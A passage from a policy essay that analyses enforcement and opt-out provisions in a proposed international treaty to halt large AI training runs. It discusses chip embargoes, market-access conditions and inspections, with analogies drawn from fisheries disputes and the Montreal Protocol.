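Such penalties would work slowly against states that already have large stocks of chips. Based on the draft's estimate of chip speed, about 1,600 high-end chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week, and they would have cost about 50 million dollars in 2025. An embargo on new chips would not stop a state with that many from breaking the limit, though it could prevent much larger runs later. China also has its own chip manufacturers, and the United States could block any Council decision against itself.

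Automatic penalties would avoid the second problem. Each supplier could promise in advance to stop deliveries as soon as inspectors reported a prohibited run, without waiting for the Council. Even so, suppliers might hesitate to punish an important customer or ally, as the United States did when it chose not to penalise Norway for whaling.

Countries with few chips could restrict access to their markets instead. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and audits. Like the port closures in the North Atlantic, this would not need the consent of the target state. It would put more pressure on a company that sells abroad than on a military programme.

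Any penalty also has to be large enough to deter states when a halt is triggered. The moderate penalty that Rosendorff and Milner favour for trade would be too small, because even one crisis exception by a leading state would defeat a halt treaty. The closer a government believes it is to a decisive advantage, the larger the penalty it will accept to continue training, so a penalty that looked severe at ratification may be too small when the trigger is met.

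### Whether a ban on opt-outs would make a difference

Supporters of opt-outs can reasonably reply that a state determined to train AI will leave the treaty anyway. Scher and colleagues themselves note that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A leading state's departure would damage a halt as much as its objection would.

But a state usually loses more by withdrawing. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate large quantities of AI chips, so a state that left would lose its legal access to them. It would also remain exposed to what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A single state may take these actions without the Council's prior approval if there is credible evidence of prohibited development. Canada's arrest of the *Estai*, which no treaty permitted, was a much milder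 form of the same remedy.

A right to object would weaken this deterrent. The draft authorises protective actions against activities that violate its rules. If the treaty exempted an objector from the halt, the objector could argue that its training violated no rules and that an attack on its data centres was therefore unlawful. It would also keep its place in the treaty and might continue to take part in decisions about everyone else's training. People who worry that protective actions could start a war may see some advantage in making them harder to justify, but the exemption would make objecting much more attractive than leaving.

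A second reply, and the better argument for an opt-out, is that a state that objects but stays in the agreement still accepts inspection, while a state that leaves may close its data centres to everyone. If inspectors can see the size of the objector's training runs, other governments have less reason to assume the worst, and they may get a warning before a dangerous system is finished. Other states can similarly use Russia's announced redfish quota to estimate its catch.

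Inspection may prevent a disaster if the other governments can respond to the warning by cutting off chips or persuading the objector to stop. If they can do neither, they will learn that they are losing the race, which may lead them to resume training sooner. The objector would also have to accept inspection of the activity it had refused to stop, and under the draft the United States or China could block a challenge inspection.

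Negotiators could keep much of this benefit by allowing objections only to less critical rules, such as notice periods for moving chips or the details of reporting, and not to the halt or to inspections. There is some precedent in the Montreal Protocol, whose members cannot opt out of adjustments. It is much less certain that the United States and China would accept the same for AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives them vetoes instead of opt-outs, which reflects that doubt. A veto by either could undo a halt for everyone.
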